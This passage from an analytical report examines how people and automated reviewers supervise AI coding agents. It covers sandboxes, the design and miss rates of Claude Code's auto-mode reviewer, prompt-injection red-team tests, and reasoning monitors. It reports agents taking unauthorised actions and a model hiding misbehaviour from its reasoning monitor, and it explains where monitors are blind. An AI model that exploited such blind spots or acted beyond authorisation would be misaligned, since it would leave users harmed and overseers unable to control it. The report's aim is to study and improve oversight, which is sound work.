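| Anthropic | Single actions by a coding agent | 1,053 paid testers | Refusing one dangerous command |
| Yan | Everyday actions in a simulated day | 113 people without software backgrounds | Blocking actions beyond the request |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Finished code that they could test and edit | 36 people who knew basic Python | Fixing a hidden defect |
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, third study | Finished answers from a browser agent | 12 technology employees | Judging correctly whether an answer was right |
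| Chen and colleagues | An agent working on live websites | 48 people | Fewer problematic actions, and stopping those that occurred |
| Sabouri and colleagues | A spreadsheet agent, step by step | 16 graduate students and finance professionals | Completing the parts of the task correctly |

People missed a large share of errors in all four studies that report how many they caught, from about 40 per cent in Yan's approval group to 86 per cent in Anthropic's experiment. The rates aren't directly comparable, because fixing a subtle programming defect is harder than refusing an obviously dangerous command. Surprisingly, the errors that were easiest to recognise had the lowest catch rate.

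Catch rates may have differed between the studies because errors were more frequent in some than in others. Dissanayake and colleagues put a defect in two thirds of their tasks, half of the answers in the third Magentic-UI study were wrong, and 7 of the 18 actions in Yan's study overreached. People who keep finding errors have a reason to keep looking. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous prompt in a long run of ordinary ones, which is closer to supervising an agent that usually behaves well. If this explanation is right, the higher catch rates would fall in everyday use, and would fall further as agents improve. Testing it would require showing different groups the same errors at different frequencies.

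The studies agree more closely that people's feelings are a poor guide to how well they supervise. Participants were highly confident even when they had missed silent defects, the final Magentic-UI interface made people surer of wrong answers, and people trusted Pista more although it improved the result little. A company that chooses an oversight tool because users like it could therefore end up with more confident supervisors who catch no more errors.

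The studies show that neither display design is an obvious solution, but they are too small to show that the designs make no difference. Participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each Magentic-UI interface, but a sample this small could easily produce that result even if the true difference were more than 20 percentage points in either direction. Pista's three-point advantage is likewise consistent with a real benefit or a real loss.

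These experiments also don't settle whether it is better to take part while the agent works or to review afterwards. A fair test would give two comparable groups the same faulty agent and the same amount of time, with one group supervising each step and the other using a good review tool at the end. It would also need to last longer than the Magentic-UI and Pista sessions, which took about an hour, because a person who reads every step when a tool is unfamiliar may be clicking through the steps without reading them a month later.

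## Tests of automated reviewers and technical limits

Supervisors missed many errors in these experiments, so developers also need safeguards that work when nobody is paying attention. An operating system or a harness can block certain actions regardless of the agent's reasoning. When a fixed rule can't separate good actions from bad ones, developers can have a second model decide.

### Limits that need no judgement

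A sandbox blocks anything outside a boundary set in advance. In Claude Code, the operating system enforces this boundary for files and network connections, according to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*. The user chooses which folders and network hosts the agent can reach. Safe commands inside the boundary run without a prompt, and an attempt to go outside it triggers an immediate notification, as InfoQ (2025) explains. An agent in such a sandbox can't delete branches on a server that the user hasn't allowed. But if the user allows the server so that the agent can upload its work, the sandbox alone no longer prevents the deletion, because it only restricts which servers the agent can reach.

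Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in the company's own use. This should help with approval fatigue, but the figure doesn't measure how much harm the sandbox prevented. Anthropic also notes that someone has to configure each new capability for the sandbox, and that any task needing network or host access breaks the isolation.

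Narrow credentials limit what an agent can do, but some tasks then fail because the agent lacks a permission it needs. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that choose the permissions for each task. A small model trained for the purpose withheld at least one necessary permission in 21 per cent of tasks. Claude Haiku, a small general model from Anthropic, did so in 11 per cent, but left more risk in place. A third model granted so few permissions that it withheld at least one necessary permission in 43 per cent of tasks. The paper recommends being strict with high-risk permissions and generous with low-risk ones.

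Spending caps stop an agent that keeps trying without making progress, but they do little against a destructive command, which may cost only a few cents to issue. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) capped each run of Claude Code at $5 and ten minutes. Across the 127 completed runs, which cost about 13 cents each on average, the agent attempted 142 actions that the user had not authorised.

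Allow and deny rules are quick and predictable, but a rule that matches the text of a command can permit far more than its author intended. Anthropic found that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands. Many of these rules allowed any program in a general-purpose language such as Python to run, which is nearly the same as allowing everything. It also matters who can change the rules. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), settings stored in a project can't select the mode that skips permission checks, but they can make Claude Code ignore the user's default mode and start the session in the built-in default, which in recent versions is auto mode. Someone who prefers to approve each action therefore has reason to check the mode after opening a stranger's repository.

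### Undoing the damage

Version control and backups can make harm temporary, though they don't prevent it. Somebody still has to choose what to restore and how. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent should do this after causing harm. In one scenario, an agent posts a file of sensitive employee data in a public chat channel. It then deletes the message, checks who still has access, posts the file in the right channel and tells the people concerned. These steps don't help if somebody has already copied the data.

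Li and colleagues collected 1,130 comparisons between pairs of written plans to find out what people want from a recovery. People tended to prefer quick, focused plans, even when they were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. In scenarios about mental health support, people gave more weight to clear communication and the user's own choice.

They often disagreed, though. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and the researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa:

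κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.15. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of the pairs, people agreed on about 57 or 58 per cent of them. An agent that picks the recovery most people prefer will therefore often pick one that its user would not have chosen.

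Li and colleagues then trained a small model on these preferences and used it to choose among ten recovery plans written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested this method on BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a virtual Linux desktop. They estimate that people would prefer the resulting recoveries to those of Sonnet 4.5 alone 67 per cent of the time. When another model used written criteria to choose the plan instead, the estimate was 61 per cent.

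These percentages show which recovery people preferred, and either recovery may have left some of the damage in place. The method also assumes that something has already detected the harm, so it would not help if an agent deleted the wrong branches and nothing flagged the mistake.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with an automated reviewer. When Anthropic described the design in March 2026, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each tool call goes through these steps:

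1. The harness checks whether the call can change anything. Reading and searching files can't, so these calls run immediately. So do calls that match the user's own allow rules, except that auto mode sets aside rules broad enough to permit almost any program.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run without review, because people can inspect and reverse them through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the reviewer, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and the starting of sub-agents. The reviewer makes a fast check and answers only yes or no. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
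4. If the fast check allows the call, it runs. If not, the reviewer considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding. Most calls never reach this slower and more expensive check.
5. If the reviewer still blocks the call, the harness returns the reason to the agent and tells it to look for a safer way without trying to get around the block.
6. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops the agent and turns to a person. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the harness ends the process.

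The reviewer works from a description of what the user trusts, more than 20 rules about what to block, and a short list of exceptions. By default it trusts only the repository the agent is working in. It also has to distinguish actions the user authorised from actions that merely relate to the user's goal. For example, it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, which doesn't authorise a repair.

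A separate check for prompt injection scans the results of tool calls before the agent reads them and adds a warning to any that seem to contain hidden instructions.

### What the reviewer sees

The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's messages because the agent could persuade the reviewer to allow a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved something similar. It also removes the results of tool calls because an attacker could hide instructions in them.

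Anthropic also tried giving the reviewer different information. When it was given the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a test of overeager actions. When it was given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked things the user had clearly asked for.

This design withholds some facts the reviewer needs. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123", the reviewer can't check whether that name came from a list of the user's jobs or the agent made it up. If the agent tries to delete a branch, the reviewer receives the command but not the earlier result showing who created the branch. Anthropic accepts this limitation because the design protects better against injected instructions.

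Sub-agents need extra checks because they receive their instructions from another agent. A reviewer that saw only the sub-agent's work would mistake those instructions for the user's and treat every task as authorised. The reviewer therefore examines the assignment when the main agent hands it over, and can refuse it. When the sub-agent finishes, the reviewer checks all its actions in case something the sub-agent read diverted it from the assignment. If the reviewer finds a problem at that stage, it only warns the main agent.

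### Error rates and base rates

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions:

| Actions tested | Error measured | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tool calls from employees' work | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Harmful actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Harmful actions let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

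The slower check makes auto mode practical for long tasks. In a session with 200 reviewed calls, all harmless, the fast check alone would block about 17, close to the limit at which the harness stops the agent. With both checks, the session has a 45 per cent chance of no false blocks.

Even so, most blocks may be mistakes, because harmful actions are rare. Suppose an agent attempts 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. With both checks, the reviewer blocks about 40 of the harmless actions (0.4 per cent) and about 8 of the harmful ones (83 per cent), so only 8 of the 48 blocks, or one in six, are correct. With the fast check alone, about one in 90 would be correct. A person who investigates the blocks will mostly find harmless commands and may start to dismiss new blocks, just as people learn to click through permission prompts.

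In the same example, the slower check prevents 810 false blocks but lets through about one more harmful action. The slower check is worthwhile if that action would do less damage than the false blocks. If each false block wastes half a minute, the action would have to waste less than about 390 minutes of work. For an agent with access to a company's live systems, where one mistake could do far more damage, blocking on the fast check alone might be better despite the interruptions.

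The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, nine of which the reviewer missed. The true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 9 and 30 per cent. Anthropic also used its set of overeager actions to adjust the fast check, so the reviewer might do worse on new ones. The set contains only actions that an employee refused or that somebody flagged afterwards. It leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which an automated reviewer may also find harder to catch.

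In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions, but the drawbacks of every change outweighed the benefits.

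### An independent test with unclear requests

Ji and colleagues built the benchmark AmPermBench to test this weakness. It contains 128 requests for an agent to delete old branches, cancel jobs on a shared computer, restart services or remove stored files. The requests vary in how clearly they name the target, how many things they could affect, and whether they concern a live system. The items that the user may change are next to similar ones that belong to someone else or to another piece of work, and fixed rules determine which are which.

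Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked through the requests in auto mode and attempted 253 actions that would change something:

| Task | Unauthorised actions blocked | Permitted actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Cancelling jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Restarting services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| Removing stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Total | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

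Auto mode let through 81 per cent of the unauthorised actions in the benchmark, compared with 17 per cent in Anthropic's test. Part of the difference comes from edits to project files, which auto mode deliberately leaves unreviewed and which account for 51 of the 115 misses. Some of the benchmark's project files record the state of jobs and stored data, so an edit can do more than change code. Version control might restore such a file, but it would not undo what another system had already done in response to the edit.

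Without those edits, the reviewer still missed 70 per cent of the unauthorised actions it examined and blocked 32 per cent of the permitted ones. These results probably differ from Anthropic's mainly because of the choice of cases. Anthropic's overeager actions had seemed wrong to somebody, whereas an unauthorised action in AmPermBench may differ from a permitted one only in a ticket number or an owner's name. A reviewer that can't see the results of tool calls often can't check such details. Ji and colleagues stress that the two rates were measured on different kinds of work, and that theirs doesn't show an error in Anthropic's measurement.

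The reviewer seems to react more to how dangerous a command looks than to whether the user authorised it. On live systems it caught 25 per cent of unauthorised actions, up from 12 per cent, but it also blocked 35 per cent of permitted actions, up from 9 per cent. It missed more unauthorised actions when a request named a single target than when it covered many, though the mix of tasks explains some of the difference.

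On AmPermBench, 27 of the reviewer's 49 blocks were correct, compared with one in six in the earlier example. The share was higher, despite the reviewer's much worse error rates, because more than half of the agent's actions were unauthorised. A company can therefore tell little about a reviewer's quality from the share of correct blocks in its logs unless it also knows how often its agents act without authorisation.

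The agent completed 32.8 per cent of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7 per cent with no permission checks. The difference is only four tasks, with one run of each, so it could easily be due to chance. The largest improvement was in tasks that involved restarting services, where safe completions rose from 14 to 19. The reviewer correctly blocked only one action in those tasks, which can't explain all five extra successes.

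The benchmark uses simulated systems, a single agent model and the version of auto mode from April 2026. Another model judged whether each action was authorised, and a person who checked 50 of its judgements agreed with 44. These limitations are unlikely to explain the full difference between a rate of 81 per cent and one near 17, but Anthropic has since changed the reviewer.

### Giving the reviewer more facts

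Some of those changes give the reviewer information it previously lacked. Anthropic reports that the reviewer is now shown the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved changes. Before an upload, it checks whether the destination is public or private. Sending secrets or private code outside is now a "hard deny", which the reviewer should refuse even if the user asks for it. To do it anyway, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. A hard deny is less certain than a sandbox that blocks the connection, because the reviewer must first recognise that a command would send data out.

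For most other actions, the user's request counts heavily. *Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access different safeguards leave open, found that auto mode allowed every test call when the instruction came in the user's own message. This fits a design that aims to stop agents from exceeding their instructions, but it gives little protection to a user whose instruction is a mistake.

A request can also have effects that the user doesn't know about. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command that the user had asked for, but the command had an effect that its text didn't reveal. One command was supposed to copy a project to a test location but also overwrote its source code. The other was supposed to update a database but also deleted three tables.

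The paper's own system gives the reviewer a short report of what a command does in a sandbox, such as which files it changes. In both cases the report led the reviewer to block the command, and the agent then found a safe way to finish. The median approval took 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the cost per task rose from 1.7 to 1.9 cents. The sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. The added time and expense are small for a check that catches hidden side effects on files and databases. Emails and payments would be harder to test this way because the sandbox would have to imitate the outside service.

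### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research tested the reviewer against attacks in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted artificial harmful actions into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic a set of those the reviewer missed. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings. The share of all attacks that the reviewer missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

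Apollo had also kept some attacks secret, so Anthropic could not have adapted the reviewer to them. The new version caught about half of the secret attacks that the old one had missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those that the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless actions the new version blocked, so some of the gain could come from blocking more actions of all kinds. Anthropic also doesn't state who paid for the work.

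Anthropic commissioned another outside company, Trajectory Labs, to run a prompt injection test. Trajectory Labs used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. An attack counted as successful if the agent did something irreversible and harmful to the user, such as sending out private data. The comparison included OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, which has its own automated reviewer, Auto-review.

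*When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains how automatic review works in Codex. The sandbox handles routine actions, and the reviewer considers actions that need permissions beyond the sandbox, such as network requests. The reviewer receives the user's messages, the agent's messages, the earlier commands and the proposed action. It can also open relevant files, so if the user asks the agent to run a project's tests, the reviewer can read the test script before approving the command. It has more information than Anthropic's reviewer, but the agent's explanations can also influence it.

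| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without a reviewer | Attacks that succeeded with a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0 of 720 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

Claude's impressive result is hardly a test of auto mode, because the models resisted nearly every attack without it and the reviewer had almost nothing to stop. The evidence for OpenAI's reviewer is better, since attacks succeeded about 70 per cent less often with Auto-review than with full access. The sandbox may account for some of that reduction.

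An attack could still work despite the zero successes. The 720 attempts repeat 72 scenarios, and zero successes in 72 is compatible with a success rate of up to 4 per cent in similar scenarios. The attacks had been developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and an attacker who could practise on the newer ones might do better. Trajectory Labs used its own connection to the browser, which left out the protections in both companies' browser extensions. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison.

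### Predicting what a user would allow

An automated reviewer that applies the same rules to everyone can't account for one user being happy to share a calendar when another is not. Wu, Yang and colleagues tried to predict such choices in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked about 200 people to imagine training a personal assistant and to decide which data it could share with which tools. Participants could let the assistant share data always, never, or only after asking them again. They were most willing to allow automatic sharing for entertainment and least willing for finance.

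The prediction system gives a language model the user's earlier decisions and the choices of people who decided similarly. Its predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time. People allowed access in 69 per cent of the test decisions, so always predicting yes would have been right that often, which makes the system's result less impressive than it sounds. For a user with no earlier decisions, the system was right only 66.9 per cent of the time, slightly worse than always predicting yes. With decisions from one to four earlier requests, it was right 77.7 per cent of the time.

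Wrong approvals matter more than overall accuracy. The system granted access in 15.2 per cent of the cases in which the user would have refused. When it decides only the requests it is confident about, its accuracy rises to 94.4 per cent, but it handles only 25.9 per cent of requests and leaves the rest to the user.

The test also left out every decision for which participants wanted the assistant to ask again, and those are likely to be the hard ones. A system that predicts people's choices will also copy their mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78 per cent of the time, so a system that predicted those choices perfectly would still share data that the tool didn't need.

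### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Every reviewer described so far judges an agent's actions. A reasoning monitor instead reads the model's chain of thought, the text it writes while working out what to do next. If the model writes that the user probably meant local branches but that it will delete the remote ones too, the monitor can detect the problem even though the command looks ordinary.

Anthropic considers this a complement to auto mode. An action reviewer can catch a model that hides its intentions but attempts something against the rules, while a reasoning monitor may catch one whose actions look harmless but whose reasoning reveals its intentions. If the reviewer misses 17 per cent of harmful actions and the monitor misses half, only 8.5 per cent get past both, provided their mistakes are unrelated. More would get through if both tend to miss the same cases. This could easily happen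 with overeager actions, because an agent that believes the user agreed has no bad intention to reveal.

A reasoning monitor also depends on the model continuing to write down what influences its decisions. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to reveal misbehaviour in its reasoning, so the same monitor will miss a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the monitor raised fewer than half as many serious flags for Astra as for Sol. That difference could be due entirely to missed cases if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour. But Astra also caused fewer harmful outcomes in the tests with workplace software, where the damage is visible in the agent's actions, so at least part of the improvement is probably real.

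## Usage data from deployed agents

Experiments measure how well supervisors and automated reviewers do on cases researchers choose. Companies that run agents also have records of ordinary work, where people have deadlines and mistakes can have real consequences for them. These records cover far more people than any experiment, but they rarely show why someone approved an action or whether it did harm.

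### Two sources of data

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is Claude Code, where the company can follow a session from start to finish and measure how long the agent works and when the user steps in. But Claude Code is only one product, and people use it overwhelmingly for software.

The other source is Anthropic's public API, which thousands of customers use to run their own agents on Claude. It covers more kinds of work, but Anthropic can analyse only individual tool calls because it can't reliably group them into sessions. If a customer's agent lists forty branches and then deletes them, Anthropic can't tell how the deletion fits into the whole job.

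Privacy rules prevent Anthropic's researchers from reading the underlying material, so a Claude model classifies it. Many of the study's figures are therefore based on a Claude model's judgements about work that Claude did.

### Running time and the "deployment overhang"

The study measures a turn from when Claude Code starts working until it finishes, it asks a question, or the user stops it. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat after mid-January, as the number of users doubled and people returned from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

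The longest turns grew steadily, without a jump at each new model release. Anthropic takes this as a sign of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more independence than people give them. It also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code, where the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025 while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

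Neither trend is strong evidence of unused ability. People may take weeks to trust a new model with harder jobs, so better models could also produce a steady rise. And if staff intervened less because the agent had improved, they were already using the new ability.

Anthropic also compares the longest turns, about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, with METR's 50 per cent time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5. But the horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the agent runs. An agent that does five hours of human work in 40 minutes would have a 40-minute turn even if nobody restricted it. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures aren't directly comparable, but still concludes that people give models less autonomy than they can handle.

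OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) gives more direct evidence of whether agents can manage long tasks alone. It used an automated classifier to judge how well agents did on tasks from the company's own researchers. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents had succeeded on 80 per cent of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40 per cent without help.

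The classifier could be wrong, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Some interventions may also have been unnecessary. If most were, the overhang is real. Testing this would require comparing agents' results on similar tasks with more and less supervision.

### What experienced users do differently

People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent among people with around 10 sessions.

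Anthropic's explanation is that users check each action in advance at first, but with experience let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from "in the loop" to "on the loop". This is plausible, but other explanations also fit. The analysis included only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have supervised the agent differently from the start. Experienced users may also give the agent longer jobs, so there is more time to interrupt each turn.

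Many interruptions have little to do with preventing harm. Users most often interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. Another 17 per cent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons as everyone else, they do so to correct or inform the agent in about 3 turns out of 100.

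Claude Code also stops itself to ask questions. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops), while 13 per cent of stops were to clarify a vague request and 11 per cent were to get approval for an action. Because it asks more when the work is harder, Claude seems to have some sense of its own uncertainty. But the study counts only the questions Claude asked, so it doesn't measure how often Claude guessed when it should have asked.

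### Almost a million tool calls

For the API, Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls. Claude's classifications gave these shares:

| What Claude judged from the context | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A person is involved in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |

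The figures for safeguards and human involvement are probably too high. Anthropic checked Claude's classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake a message that an agent was moderating for one from a person directing the agent. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. However, the estimates might miss reviews that a customer's staff carry out later in software Anthropic can't observe. Even if the 73 per cent figure is correct, it doesn't mean that people approved 73 per cent of the calls, because "involved in some way" includes much looser supervision.

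The share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8 per cent, because that figure is a share of calls. It amounts to one call in 125, and an agent may make more calls than that in a single long job. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits to files, and nearly half of the calls came from software engineering. Some of the most alarming actions may have been harmless, though. Anthropic can't tell whether a financial trade was real, and it believes that many apparent data thefts were security tests.

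People seemed to be involved in 87 per cent of calls on the simplest tasks but 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, so people may supervise agents least closely on the tasks where mistakes are hardest to spot.

### Approvals, plans and settings

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 per cent. Anthropic suggests that many people approve the prompts without reading them.

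The approval rate alone can't show that people are inattentive, because a perfect supervisor would approve 97 per cent of prompts if three in a hundred deserved a refusal. The experiment with 1,053 testers is much better evidence of inattention, because each tester was given a command they should have refused. The rise from 93 per cent could mean that people became less careful, but better agents or a different mix of users could also explain it.

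When Claude Code presented a plan, users rejected it 39 per cent of the time. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than single commands. That may be true, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone may reject a safe one because they prefer another design. Plans are also much rarer than prompts. At these rates, a session with one plan and 50 prompts would average 0.4 rejected plans and 1.5 refused prompts.

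Many users had turned off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips nearly all permission checks, and 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. About 5 per cent of active command-line users had a rule that allowed every shell command. The 97 per cent figure therefore covers only the prompts that people still received.

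Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode* recommends skipping permission checks only inside isolated containers or virtual machines, where an agent can do less damage. The usage figures don't show how many people followed this advice. A programmer who turns off permission prompts inside a well-isolated container may be safer than one who approves every command on a company server.

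### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared how often serious harm occurred with manual approval and with auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged and whose account holders had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. It also scored how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

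In 6.3 per cent of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4 per cent of the flagged auto mode sessions, there was harm of severity 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic found that the rate was higher in the manual sessions at every severity level it tested.

This doesn't establish that auto mode prevented the harm, because users chose which mode to work in. If they follow Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves, the most dangerous work ends up in manual sessions, which will contain more serious harm even if both modes are equally safe. The comparison could also be biased against auto mode, since people use it for longer jobs, which offer more opportunities for something to go wrong.

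The comparison can also mislead because it covers only flagged sessions. Suppose people run 100,000 sessions in each mode, 63 in each cause serious harm, and the safety systems flag all the harmful ones. If the systems flag 1,000 manual sessions in total, the rate of serious harm among them is 6.3 per cent. If they flag 2,625 auto mode sessions, perhaps because attempts that the reviewer blocked also raise a flag, the rate is 2.4 per cent. The two modes would be equally safe but produce the percentages that Anthropic reported. Anthropic doesn't state how many sessions its systems flagged in each mode, so readers can't calculate the margin of error either.

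Anthropic reports that, among the Team and Enterprise customers that had adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25 per cent more pull requests, but the most productive programmers may simply have been the first to try it.

### After auto mode became the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. According to its documentation, recent versions start in auto mode on every plan unless a setting changes this.

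The clearest effect is fewer requests for human approval. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's site, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI report that Codex sessions with an automated reviewer stop for human approval about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval. Both figures date from before Anthropic changed the default, and neither measures whether harm became more or less common.

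Vorwerck also reports that since mid-May the reviewer has blocked at least one call in about 10 per cent of sessions at Gusto, a business software company. She presents this as evidence that the reviewer is "doing real work". However, mistaken blocks alone could produce that share. At the false positive rate of 0.4 per cent that Anthropic measured, a session with 26 harmless calls under review has a 10 per cent chance of at least one mistaken block.

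Some of the customers in the article keep certain decisions for themselves. An engineer at Gusto checks each call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the feature, so they aren't typical. But their exceptions fit the rule for when an agent should ask, because a mistake in either case could be damaging or impossible to undo.

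Anthropic gave no harm rates from after the August switch when it announced in October that most of its other apps would follow. The switch could provide better evidence than the flagged sessions because enterprise customers kept the old default for longer, so Anthropic could compare how harm changed among them and among users whose default had switched over those weeks. Grouping everyone by their default, including people who changed their own setting, would make the result much less distorted by users' choices.

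### The load on human review

When people approve fewer individual actions, more of the checking must happen after the work is finished. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies this at a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as written by AI.

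| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated review | 19% | 84% |
| Share that the company accepted (merged) | 91% | 85% |

Output per developer rose by a factor of 2.09. Because the company also had more active developers, total pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1. The number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment.

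For every 100 pull requests before the change, there were about 310 afterwards. The number with a reviewer's comment rose from 39 to about 65, so reviewers didn't do less work overall, but the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99.

The rise in output is not all due to AI. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their more cautious estimate is that AI use raised output by 46%. The review figures have no such comparison and describe one company's overall trend. The company also did not limit spending on AI tools, so other companies may see smaller gains and less pressure on reviewers.

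The share of pull requests that undid an earlier one fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers consider this evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a company undoes a change only after somebody notices a problem, and people were looking at a smaller share of the code. The merge rate is no better a measure of quality, because more lenient review would also keep it high.

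Other studies differ on how much attention people give to AI-written code. At He and colleagues' company, AI-written pull requests took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance than other pull requests of similar size by the same author. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests were merged faster on average than people's, perhaps because they were narrower in scope. However, pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than people's did. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review.

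Part of the difference may come from who uses the agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations with AI projects. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically 8.1 percentage points less likely to be reviewed by another person. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of prolific contributors may account for it. Contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators" had a review rate of about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they had agents, which was already lower than other people's. Their rate later fell below 30 per cent.

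People are also starting to supervise several agents at once. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses OpenAI's data on Codex and reports that more than 10 per cent of users ran at least three agents at the same time at some point each week. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. These figures count what people asked for, and agents may not have completed all of it.

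By mid-August, the agents used by OpenAI's own research staff were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every workday of human labour. At that ratio, a researcher who did nothing but supervise could spend only about 19 minutes on each hour of an agent's work.

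## Incident reports

In an incident report, investigators reconstruct one failure in order, starting with what the agent was supposed to do and ending with when people noticed and how they responded. Usage data cover a lot of uneventful work but rarely show how a serious failure unfolded. Three OpenAI incidents from 2026 are well documented, in part because the company published its own findings and outsiders also investigated.

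### A result posted in public

In the first half of 2026, a few OpenAI staff used an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes several of the model's failures that the company's earlier tests had not caught.

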